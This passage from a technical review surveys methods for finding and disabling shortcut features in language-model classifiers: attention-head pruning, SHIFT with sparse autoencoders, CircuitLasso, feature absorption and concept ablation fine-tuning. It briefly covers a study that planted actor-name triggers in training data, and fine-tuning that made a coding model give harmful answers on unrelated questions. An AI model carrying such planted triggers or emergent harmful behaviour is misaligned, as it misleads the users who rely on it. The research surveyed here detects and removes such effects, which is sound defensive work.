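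Removing attention heads worked well for one kind of shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 to classify short extracts from film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the training set. The classifier learned to rely on the names. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with the output it produced when the same review contained a neutral name, and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. Three heads in the last two layers accounted for most of the effect. These heads attended more to the planted names than to random ones, and pushed the classifier towards a label based on the name.

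The table shows accuracy in percent before and after they disabled heads of this kind. A misleading name is one linked to the opposite label in the training data.

| Test reviews | Original name, before | Misleading name, before | Original name, after | Misleading name, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 82.5 | 62.9 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| negative | 72.5 | 31.6 | 73.1 | 61.8 |

The average drop caused by a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, with almost no change on reviews that kept their original names. The remaining drop was mostly in negative reviews, where a misleading name still caused a drop of 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, and that other shortcuts may take a different path through the network. The shortcut they studied was also unusually clean, with one name per class that never appeared with the wrong label.

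No users took part, since a computer selected the heads by their effect on the label scores. But the researchers also developed a way to divide a head's effect among the words of a text, which is what a word cloud for heads would require. The share of word i is

A_i · LD(x_i·W_VO)

Here x_i is the word's vector when it reaches the head, and A_i is the attention it receives. The matrix W_VO holds the weights that the head applies to the vector, and LD measures how far the result favours one label over the other. A developer could add up these shares over the training texts and display each head's most influential words. The shares could mislead, because a word's vector also contains information from the words before it. For example, the full stop at the end of a sentence might get a large share because its vector has accumulated the meaning of the whole sentence.

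Gender bias may be harder to remove this way than an actor's name. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022) describes an attempt to reduce bias in pretrained transformers by pruning blocks of weights with an algorithm. The algorithm removed at most eight whole heads, and in some settings none, which the researchers take as a sign that the bias is spread over many heads. This evidence is indirect, because pruning blocks might leave a biased head partly intact. The researchers also found that less biased models tended to perform worse.

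In the text-generating model GPT-2, one attention head worsened all five social biases measured in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023), so removing it might reduce several at once. Single neurons in such models look less promising. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) zeroed the neuron that its method ranked highest for demographic bias, and the bias scores changed by about a tenth of a percentage point. Five of nine test prompts produced exactly the same text as before. The paper concludes that the rest of the network compensates.

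An algorithm can also learn the mask without human inspection. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) does this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such classifiers often learn that a "not" in the second sentence means it doesn't follow. The paper trains masks to steer the classifier away from the answers of a deliberately flawed model. The masks helped on sentences with negation when the flawed model had seen only the second sentence, and so had learned the negation shortcut. Two other versions, which used a weak model to stand in for unknown shortcuts, did not help on these sentences. In this case, someone had to know roughly what was wrong before the mask could fix it, so human inspection would be valuable when the shortcut is unknown.

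### What became of FIND on transformers

FIND's developers, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, did not publish a version for transformers. Their code repository mentions support for "possibly some recent transformer-based models" as a future plan. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes FIND as a framework for "simple deep text classifiers" and then moves on to explaining logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

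When members of the group turned to BERT, they asked people for a different kind of feedback. Their system HILDIF (2021) deals with the same task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example were missing. People rate how relevant the most influential examples are, and the system creates additional training examples based on their ratings. This reduced BERT's reliance on accidental patterns in the training data, but it didn't involve interpreting hidden features.

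Only one other study in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used BERT or a closely related model. In that study, by Yao and colleagues (2021), people corrected a hate speech detector by writing rules about its mistakes. For example, a rule might make "dumb" count for more when it comes directly before a hateful word. Unlike votes on word clouds, such rules can express how words combine, but writing them takes more expertise.

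Later work on removing parts of transformers has mostly not involved human inspection. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), for example, uses a gradient-based score to choose which neurons of BERT to suppress. Very few researchers seem to have tested FIND's full procedure on a transformer, in which users inspect a text classifier's features, disable the irrelevant ones and see whether the classifier improves. None of the studies of neurons and attention heads described here did so. The closest attempts used sparse autoencoders. Researchers also tried to judge the ordinary neurons of Pythia, a small language model, in the same way, but failed.

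## Do sparse autoencoders give people better features to switch off?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have given people features they can judge inside a transformer. Researchers couldn't interpret the neurons of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, but they could sort its SAE features into relevant and irrelevant ones. Disabling the irrelevant features made a classifier that had relied on gender nearly as accurate as one trained on balanced data. But most of the evidence comes from a single easy task, on which simpler methods do about as well.

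### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that developers train on the internal vectors of a larger one. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or SAE feature, has a fixed direction v_i, which is a vector of length 1, and an activation f_i, which is the amount of that direction in the current vector. For an internal vector x and a dictionary of D items,

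x = f₁·v₁ + f₂·v₂ + … + f_D·v_D + b + ε

Here b is a constant vector, and ε is the error term, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

The encoder computes the activations:

f = ReLU(W_E(x − b) + b_E)

W_E and b_E are learned weights and constants. Because of the ReLU, an activation is never negative, so each SAE feature needs only one word cloud, where a BERT feature needs two. The decoder multiplies each activation by its direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training then minimises

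‖x − x̂‖ + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_D)

The first part is the size of the error. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to exactly zero, much as Wong and colleagues' penalty did for the weights of their sparse last layer. The directions must have length 1 because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything sparser. Some designs replace the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

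The invented restaurant classifier, in which one number in the vector responded both to complaints about food and to the word "Leeds", shows what this can achieve. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and the dictionary contains a complaint direction (0.8, 0.6) and a Leeds direction (0.8, −0.6). With an activation of 2.5, a complaint gives the vector (2, 1.5) and a mention of Leeds gives (2, −1.5). The first number is 2 in both cases, so disabling it removes the complaint along with the town. But an encoder can use the second number to tell them apart:

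f_complaint = ReLU(0.625·x₁ + 0.833·x₂)

f_Leeds = ReLU(0.625·x₁ − 0.833·x₂)

For the Leeds review, these are 0 and 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 times the Leeds direction removes the town's effect, and the same edit leaves a complaint in another review unchanged. If two reviews had exactly the same vector, an SAE could not separate them either, but developers can train SAEs on earlier layers, where the vectors may still differ.

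Real dictionaries have many more items than the vectors they describe have numbers. For Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 numbers, the developers of the method described below trained dictionaries of 32,768 items on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. For the vectors that one layer passes to the next, an average of 54 to 108 items were active at each token, depending on the layer. According to *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the SAEs explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the vectors, depending on the vectors' location in the network, and the rest stayed in the error term.

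To disable an SAE feature, developers subtract f_i·v_i from x and leave everything else in place, including the error term. Removing the error term would add the SAE's own inaccuracies to the classifier, but because it stays, any trace of the unwanted cue that the SAE missed can still reach the output.

### How SHIFT selects features for inspection

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, short for "Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming", in the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* and extended the experiment in the final version of 2025. It has four steps:

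1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training texts, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Inspect these features by hand and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Disable the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same texts.

The last three steps closely resemble FIND. The selection step is new, and SHIFT needs it because the SAEs, which the researchers placed at 19 points in Pythia-70M, have more than 600,000 features in total.

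The effect of a feature on one text is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero:

E_i = m(x with f_i = 0) − m(x), where m = −log p(correct label)

For example, if disabling a feature lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, its effect is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Shortcuts also score highly, because they help the classifier predict the training labels. This is useful here because the people inspecting the features then get to see the shortcuts.

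Calculating every effect exactly would mean running the network again for each feature and each text. SHIFT instead multiplies the slope of the loss by the change in the activation:

E_i ≈ −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i

The slope for one feature is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole vector, projected onto that feature's direction v_i. A single backward pass therefore gives the slopes for every feature.

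This estimate can be far off when the slope changes between f_i and zero. For example, suppose one feature f determines the loss m = log(1 + e^(−f)), and f is 4. The true effect of disabling the feature is about 0.68. But at f = 4 the classifier is already almost certain, so the slope is only −0.018 and the estimate is 0.07. The researchers therefore averaged the slope over ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 0.9f. In the example, this gives 0.77, which is much closer. On real features, the simple estimate was mostly accurate but too low in the earliest parts of the network.

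The researchers added up each feature's effects over all the tokens of a text, averaged the totals over the training texts and kept the features above a threshold. This left 67 features for the Pythia classifier. Inspectors could miss a shortcut that worked through hundreds of weak features, because each feature could fall below the threshold.

### What the inspectors saw

For each of the 67 features, the inspectors saw the passages that activated it most in a large general text collection, and the words that the language model became more or less likely to predict when the feature was disabled. A FIND word cloud shows only what a feature responds to, not how it affects the model's predictions.

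One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so the inspectors disabled it. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to a person's profession. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names.

The passages did not come from the biographies that the classifier had to label. Since BERT neurons can respond to one pattern in novels and another on Wikipedia, a feature that looks relevant in general text might behave differently in a biography, and the inspectors would not have noticed.

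SAE features were at least much easier to interpret than neurons on this task. Marks and colleagues report that raters gave the 30 most influential SAE features an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons. The gap was smaller for randomly chosen features and neurons. However, the raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so these scores are weak evidence of what lay people could do.

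SAEs may also reduce the number of items to inspect. When Pythia-70M had to match a verb to its subject, about 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the SAEs, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. When the researchers removed the error terms from the vectors passed between layers, performance dropped sharply.

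### Professors and nurses

The experiment used a more extreme version of the Bias in Bios dataset than FIND did. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession both predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier was a linear layer on top of the frozen language model. It took the vectors from the model's next-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google for which SAEs were already available. For the Gemma classifier, they inspected 46 features and disabled 43.

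The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the predicted label matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "female", so 50 is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
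|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| random SAE features disabled | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
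| feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Based on these figures, the original Pythia classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time on female professors and male nurses. It had learned to classify almost entirely by gender instead of profession. Disabling the 55 features raised average accuracy on the two mismatched groups to about 85%, and retraining the last layer raised it to about 91%.

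On Gemma, by the same arithmetic, disabling features lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from over 99% to about 78%. Retraining reversed this drop and barely changed gender accuracy, even though using gender still helped the classifier on the training texts. Retraining therefore seems essential for Gemma but only helpful for Pythia.

### Would other choices have worked as well?

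Disabling the same number of random SAE features changed almost nothing. FIND's experiments lacked this comparison, but it is a weak test of human judgment because the random features seem to have come from the whole dictionary, and most of those would play no part in the classifier. A harder test would disable 55 random features out of the 67 influential ones. On average, this would remove about 45 of the 55 features that the inspectors rejected and about 10 of the 12 that they kept.

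The two "skylines" in the table had an unfair advantage because they used the labels of the balanced set to find whatever contributed most to predicting gender. The inspectors had no access to these labels but chose features about as well as the feature skyline did. On Pythia, the skyline picked 55 SAE features, the same number as the inspectors, and achieved the same profession accuracy but a much lower worst-group accuracy. On Gemma, it did somewhat better than the inspectors.

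The neuron skyline did the same with the model's ordinary neurons, setting them to their average values. On Pythia it removed only part of the dependence on gender, and on Gemma it made the classifier worse. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped identify the profession, so disabling them removed information about both. The inspectors couldn't have chosen neurons by hand either. One influential neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. Nobody could tell whether that helped the classifier detect gender or profession.

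The concept bottleneck is the most serious competitor, because it too needs no balanced labels. The researchers wrote down 20 words related to the task, such as "triage" and "hospital" for nurses and "tenure" and "sabbatical" for professors. They took the language model's vector for each word and subtracted the average of all 20. The classifier then received only 20 numbers per biography, the cosine similarities between the biography's vector x and each word's vector c_i:

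z_i = (x · c_i) / (‖x‖·‖c_i‖)

This limits the classifier to concepts that someone has approved in advance. On Pythia it did clearly worse than SHIFT. On Gemma, without SAEs or inspection, it came within about five points of retrained SHIFT in profession accuracy and about six in worst-group accuracy. It requires people to know which concepts matter, which is easy when classifying nurses and professors but might be hard for a task such as spotting misleading advertisements.

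### An easy task with informed inspectors

SHIFT is meant to remove shortcuts that nobody knew about beforehand, but this experiment hardly tests that. The inspectors were the researchers, who had made gender the shortcut. Anyone who knows that gender is the shortcut will quickly reject a feature that responds to "she", while an inspector who didn't know might wonder whether a feature for family life or formal titles is relevant to a person's job. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators might label features differently, but did not measure how much.

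The task may also be too easy to show that SAEs are necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, examines the Pythia experiment. Ten of the 55 disabled features belonged to the SAE on the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any layer adds context. Disabling only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the results for all 55. Disabling only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

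Much of the shortcut consisted of individual words, so one possible remedy is to delete gendered pronouns and titles from the biased training texts. In the post's test of this remedy, a classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, which matches retrained SHIFT. A classifier trained on the layer that SHIFT had used reached only 86.5%.

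Deleting words worked less well for De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose classifiers had to distinguish 28 occupations. Nurses and professors are easier to tell apart because the two jobs share little vocabulary. The post's authors conclude that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They would like to see it applied to concepts that single words do not reveal, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that flatters the user.

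### Dictionaries that lack the right item

People can only disable features that the SAE has learned. A dictionary trained on general text may have no feature for a rare concept, which then remains in the error term or spread over other features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, addressed this with specialised SAEs. They took five biographies as examples, retrieved eight million tokens of similar text from Pythia's training data, and continued training existing SAEs on it.

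Disabling features gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with the specialised SAEs and 76.0% with the general SAEs. Retraining the last layer raised these figures to 89.5% and 89.0%, eliminating most of the specialised SAEs' advantage.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the specialised SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels, not human judgement, to rank features by their contribution to gender. They then tried disabling between 1 and 200 of them and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a separate set of biographies. The figures for the general SAEs are identical to those from the original experiment, in which people chose the features without labels. The selection method may therefore account for some of the 12.5-point gain.

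In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers cut the general dictionaries from 32,768 items to 4,096 to imitate SAEs that lack relevant items. Worst-group accuracy was only 48.6% after disabling features and 57.1% after retraining the last layer, and gender accuracy stayed near 68%. Training these small dictionaries further on the biography-like texts raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8%, and to 88.5% after retraining the last layer. An incomplete dictionary can thus make the whole procedure fail, and retraining the last layer won't make up for it. Inspectors could not see the problem, because a missing item produces no word cloud.

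### Ranking features with a sparse classifier

CircuitLasso replaces SHIFT's search for influential features with ordinary regression. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) take the SAE features at a single layer, average each one over the tokens of a biography, and fit a linear classifier to the averages. A penalty pushes most weights to zero or close to it, as in Wong and colleagues' sparse last layer. Yin and Wei's team then rank the features by the size of their weights, find the gender-related ones by hand, and set those to zero. They can then use the classifier as it is or retrain it.

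CircuitLasso's approach is close to FIND, with SAE features in place of a CNN's filters. The features feed straight into the class scores, so each has a weight that people can read, and disabling it removes its entire effect. SHIFT converts the edited features back into an internal vector and adds the error term, but CircuitLasso skips that step. The classifier therefore cannot use any information about gender that is hidden from the inspectors in the error term. It also loses any useful information there, though that seems to have done little harm on this task.

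After guessing a feature's meaning from the words that activated it, the researchers also changed a word in a single text to see whether the activation changed, a check that FIND and SHIFT did not include. In a separate study of grammar, for example, the activation of a feature that seemed to detect words ending in "-self" fell from 1.35 to zero when they replaced "himself" with "him".

On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso selected 41 features in 36.5 seconds, while SHIFT took 257.6 seconds to select 49. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, CircuitLasso selected 59 in 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908 seconds to select 71. These times exclude manual inspection. At one minute per feature, a person would need about an hour to inspect the 59 features on Gemma-2-9B, so saving 13 minutes of computing would help only modestly.

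The table compares the remedies on Pythia-70M after retraining, in percent.

| Remedy | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| SHIFT with specialised SAEs | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| CircuitLasso | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| gendered words deleted before training | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The four remedies score within about one point of each other on both measures, and none of the studies reports how much such results vary from run to run. Scores on this task are already too close to the maximum to show which remedy is best.

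Results on the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, lead to the same conclusion. Retrained CircuitLasso had a profession accuracy of 96.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.5%, while the concept bottleneck, with its 20 keywords, had 94.7% and 91.5%. Yin and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness and base their main claim on speed.

Their results for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B also differ a little from the original ones. They report 65 selected features instead of 46, and 43.7% worst-group accuracy before retraining instead of 50.0%. After retraining, the two studies differ by less than one point. Details of the set-up evidently affect the list of features that people have to judge much more than they affect the final accuracy.

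CircuitLasso needs an SAE at only one layer. SHIFT may not need all 19 of its SAEs either, since *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that an automated version did well with a single SAE of a newer design. Needing fewer SAEs would make the approach more practical for developers who have to train their own.

### A tool for exploring, without an off switch

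SAEfarer, the tool five PhD students used to explore a news classifier, deals with a more ordinary situation than the professors and nurses example. Nobody planted a shortcut, so users have to find out for themselves whether anything is wrong. The classifier is a BERT model that somebody else had already trained to sort articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Kerrigan and colleagues trained an SAE on its internal vectors, with 6,144 features, of which exactly eight are active at each token.

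To help them decide where to look, SAEfarer ranks the features by their connection to the classifier's predictions and errors. For each feature, it collects the articles that activate it at least once and counts how often each predicted label occurs with each true label. The user then chooses a combination, such as articles about technology that the classifier labelled as business. The score of a feature is

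articles with that combination that activate the feature / all articles that activate the feature

Users can also rank features by overall error rate, or by how often the classifier predicts a particular label regardless of the true one. They can then open a feature to read example passages, test it on their own text, and see how the predicted probabilities change as its activation rises.

An error ranking would miss some of the most important shortcuts. For example, a feature for the name "Keith" in a newsgroup classifier would have a low error rate on held-out posts. A ranking by predicted label would be more likely to reveal it. SHIFT's ranking probably would too, because disabling the feature would reduce accuracy on the training posts.

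The ranking also measures only correlation. A feature for company names might be active in many mislabelled technology articles without influencing the label. Kerrigan and colleagues point this out, and add that their scores treat weak activations, which tend to be noisier, the same as strong ones.

The students gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". They found the rankings helpful, but several wanted to examine groups of features that activate together instead of single features. Some also doubted the quality of the SAE itself, partly because they could not interpret certain features. All five did research related to interpretability and already knew about SAEs, so other users might struggle more.

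SAEfarer does not let users disable features. Someone who found a shortcut with it would have to write separate code to subtract the feature and retrain the last layer. If the tool could disable features, users could check whether a feature linked to errors causes them. Researchers could also test whether people who don't know the shortcut in advance can choose the right SAE features to disable, which the SHIFT experiment did not test.

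## Does switching off a feature stop the classifier using the cue?

Switching off a feature does not necessarily stop the classifier using the cue, because another feature may carry the same cue. An SAE may have spread the concept over several dictionary features, or left part of it in the error term. Retraining on the original texts can then increase the weight on whatever remains of the cue. Some repairs have still worked well, probably because little of the cue was left when retraining began.

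### A second feature with the same information

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job recommendation system. Its developers can delete gender from an applicant's profile, but a first name such as "Alice" still reveals it.

Hidden features can overlap in the same way. Take an invented classifier of surgeons and nurses with three features, which respond to female pronouns, women's first names and nursing vocabulary. It calculates

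score = 2·pronouns + 1·names + 1·nursing words − 1.5

and chooses "nurse" if the score is above zero. In the training data, all the nurses are women and all the surgeons are men.

| Biography | Pronouns, names, nursing words | Original score | Pronouns disabled | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (training) | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| nurse, short text (training) | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
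| male surgeon (training) | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| female surgeon (new) | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Disabling the pronoun feature corrects the label of the female surgeon. It also makes the classifier mislabel one nurse in the training data, because that nurse's short biography contains no nursing words. Retraining fixes this error by raising the weight of names from 1 to 2 and changing the constant to −1, but the classifier then labels the female surgeon a nurse again. Pronouns no longer affect the output, but gender still does through names.

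FIND retrains the last layer on the original texts after disabling features, so the classifier may still learn to use the cue through other features. Disabling the ten best-rated features of its recurrent networks hardly reduced their performance on Yelp, which suggests that other features can easily replace the disabled ones.

### One concept in several SAE features

SAEs often divide a concept among several features, although they were meant to give each concept its own. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to increase with dictionary size. Inspectors can deal with it if they see all the parts, but if they disable only one, the others still represent the concept.

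Feature absorption is harder to notice. One SAE feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was not active on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), disabling the "short" feature lowered the correct first letter's score relative to the average wrong letter's by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction before disabling it, the effect disappeared.

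The SAE's training objective causes absorption. Suppose the word "actress" adds two perpendicular directions to the internal vector, a for "female" and b for everything else about actresses, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate item for each direction needs two activations of 1, which add 2 to the sparsity penalty. An SAE with a single item in the direction (a + b)/√2 needs one activation of √2, which adds only 1.41 and reproduces the vector equally well. The "female" item must then be inactive on "actress", or the reconstruction would contain too much of a.

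Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial vectors built from four known concepts. A small SAE recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a broader one, the item for the broader concept failed to activate whenever the narrower one appeared.

This means that disabling the "female" feature in an occupation classifier would not stop the classifier from using the gender information in the word "actress". The inspectors would probably keep the "actress" feature because it is good evidence of a job, but that feature also carries gender. The word cloud for the "female" feature would not reveal the problem, because the examples that activate it most would all be correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, therefore warns against treating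 an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. SAEs with few active features per word tended to have features that were usually right when active but missed many cases, while those with many active features missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. An SAE that is too small can have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one feature merges several concepts that often occur together, so disabling it removes too much. The evidence on absorption all comes from a spelling task, and nobody has measured how much of a classifier's shortcut absorption typically leaves intact when a feature is disabled.

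The cue might also reach the classifier through the error term, which SHIFT leaves in place. At least one result suggests that this need not matter much. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disabling a few SAE features destroyed Pythia-70M's ability to match a verb to its subject, even with every error term intact, while doing the same with ordinary neurons required disabling hundreds.

### Subtracting features and penalising weights

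Self-Regularization, the method of Wu and colleagues, tries to deal with the second-feature problem while the classifier is being trained. The classifier is a logistic regression with weights θ, which reads a text's internal vector x from the language model Mistral-7B. An SAE with 65,536 features supplies the directions v_i. For the set U of features judged irrelevant to the task, the first step subtracts whatever is active:

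x₊ = x − Σ ReLU(x·v_i)·v_i, summed over all i in U

The second step adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy(y, f(x₊)) + β·Σ |θ·v_i|, summed over the same features

Cross-entropy measures how badly the predictions f(x₊) fit the labels y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The product θ·v_i is large when the classifier's weights point along an unwanted direction. So if the SAE has split a concept into several features with similar directions, penalizing one also discourages the classifier from relying on the others, including any that the inspection missed.

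A more direct approach would penalise the covariance between each unwanted feature and the classifier's predictions. Wu and colleagues rejected it because SAE features are rarely active. For a feature active in 1% of texts, they calculate that estimating its average strength to within a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 38,416 texts.

However, their substitute measures only whether two directions are similar, so it can miss that two features occur in the same texts. In the invented classifier above, pronouns and names are separate numbers in the vector, so their directions are perpendicular. A penalty on the pronoun direction would not stop the weight of names from rising.

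Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- detecting toxic requests among 2,853 real messages to chatbots, of which about 7% were toxic
- predicting which of two chatbot conversations people prefer, for 2,985 pairs (reward modelling)
- telling which disease a patient has from 529 conversations with doctors

The training texts for the first two came from a different dataset, so those results measure out-of-distribution performance. A language model judged which features were irrelevant, following guidelines written by people. The table gives F1 for the positive class in percent, with standard deviations over six runs.

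| Version | Toxic chat | Reward modelling | Disease diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| early stopping only | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |
| best other standard method | 44.79 ± 1.83 | 71.47 ± 0.54 | 65.15 ± 3.61 |
| subtraction without penalty | 40.78 ± 2.50 | 67.54 ± 1.26 | 64.14 ± 4.15 |
| subtraction and penalty | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

Subtracting the features made little difference by itself. Results were slightly worse on two tasks and slightly better on one than with early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out texts stops improving. Adding the penalty raised F1 by 9.6 points on toxic chat, 4.9 on reward modelling and 4.0 on diagnosis, though the diagnosis gain is uncertain given the spread between runs.

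Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that removing features leaves their indirect effects in place. That is plausible, but the subtracted features may also have done little harm to begin with. The ablation doesn't test the penalty alone, so it doesn't show whether the subtraction is needed. It also doesn't test a penalty on random SAE directions, which would help separate the benefit of choosing the right features from the general benefit of restraining a classifier's weights. Spectral regularisation, which restrains the weights without regard to meaning, came within a point of the full method on reward modelling.

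Wu and colleagues trained the SAE further on each task's texts so that features never active on them could capture what the other features had missed. Without this extra training, F1 on diagnosis fell to 63.33, about the same as with early stopping.

### When retraining helps

The clearest counter-evidence comes from SHIFT, where retraining raised worst-group accuracy even though gender predicted the training labels perfectly.

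The way a linear layer learns offers a likely explanation. In each step of ordinary gradient descent, the weight of feature j changes by

Δw_j = η·Σ (y − p)·f_j, summed over the training texts

where η is the step size, y is 1 or 0 for the correct label, and p is the predicted probability. A feature with small values therefore gains weight slowly. If the inspectors have removed most of the information about gender, the remnant is faint, and the layer can reduce its errors much faster by relying on words like "hospital" and "tenure". In the invented example, the name feature was as strong as the pronoun feature, and one nurse's biography had no other evidence to offer.

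The experiment with cut-down dictionaries fits this explanation, since more information about gender remained there and the classifier still relied on it after retraining. In FIND's experiments on religious web pages, disabling features and retraining on the same flawed texts also helped. Leakage is therefore a risk that developers should test for, but it does not mean that every repair will fail.

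### Disabling during training or afterwards

All of these methods leave the underlying network as it is and change only what the classifier reads from it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes while the network itself is learning. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a new task. During this training, CAFT removes the directions of an unwanted concept from the internal vectors. For a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

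h′ = h − (h·v)·v

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as removing the component along a concept's direction in both the forward and the backward pass. In the forward pass, this stops later layers from reading the concept from that direction. In the backward pass, the training signal loses the same component, so training does not push earlier layers to write the concept there. The aim is for the model to learn the task without coming to depend on the concept.

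The tests so far involve models that generate text. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, for example, can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists CAFT's results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell from 4.0% to 0.5% when the directions came from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation, but only to 2.4% when they came from an SAE. The score on the coding task fell from 93.9% to 84.8% with principal component analysis and to 87.3% with the SAE.

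Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also directly compared removing a direction during training with removing it only when the finished model was answering questions. They used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and found the direction automatically from the weight changes in an ordinary fine-tune. One dataset contained subtly wrong medical advice, and the unwanted effect was harmful answers on other subjects. The other contained financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts, and the unwanted effect was a shift to the right on other political questions. Before training on the financial advice, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336.

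| Direction removed | Harmful answers (%) | Medical task score (0–5) | Right-leaning answers | Financial content score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2.7 | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| during training | 1.3 | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| afterwards | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |

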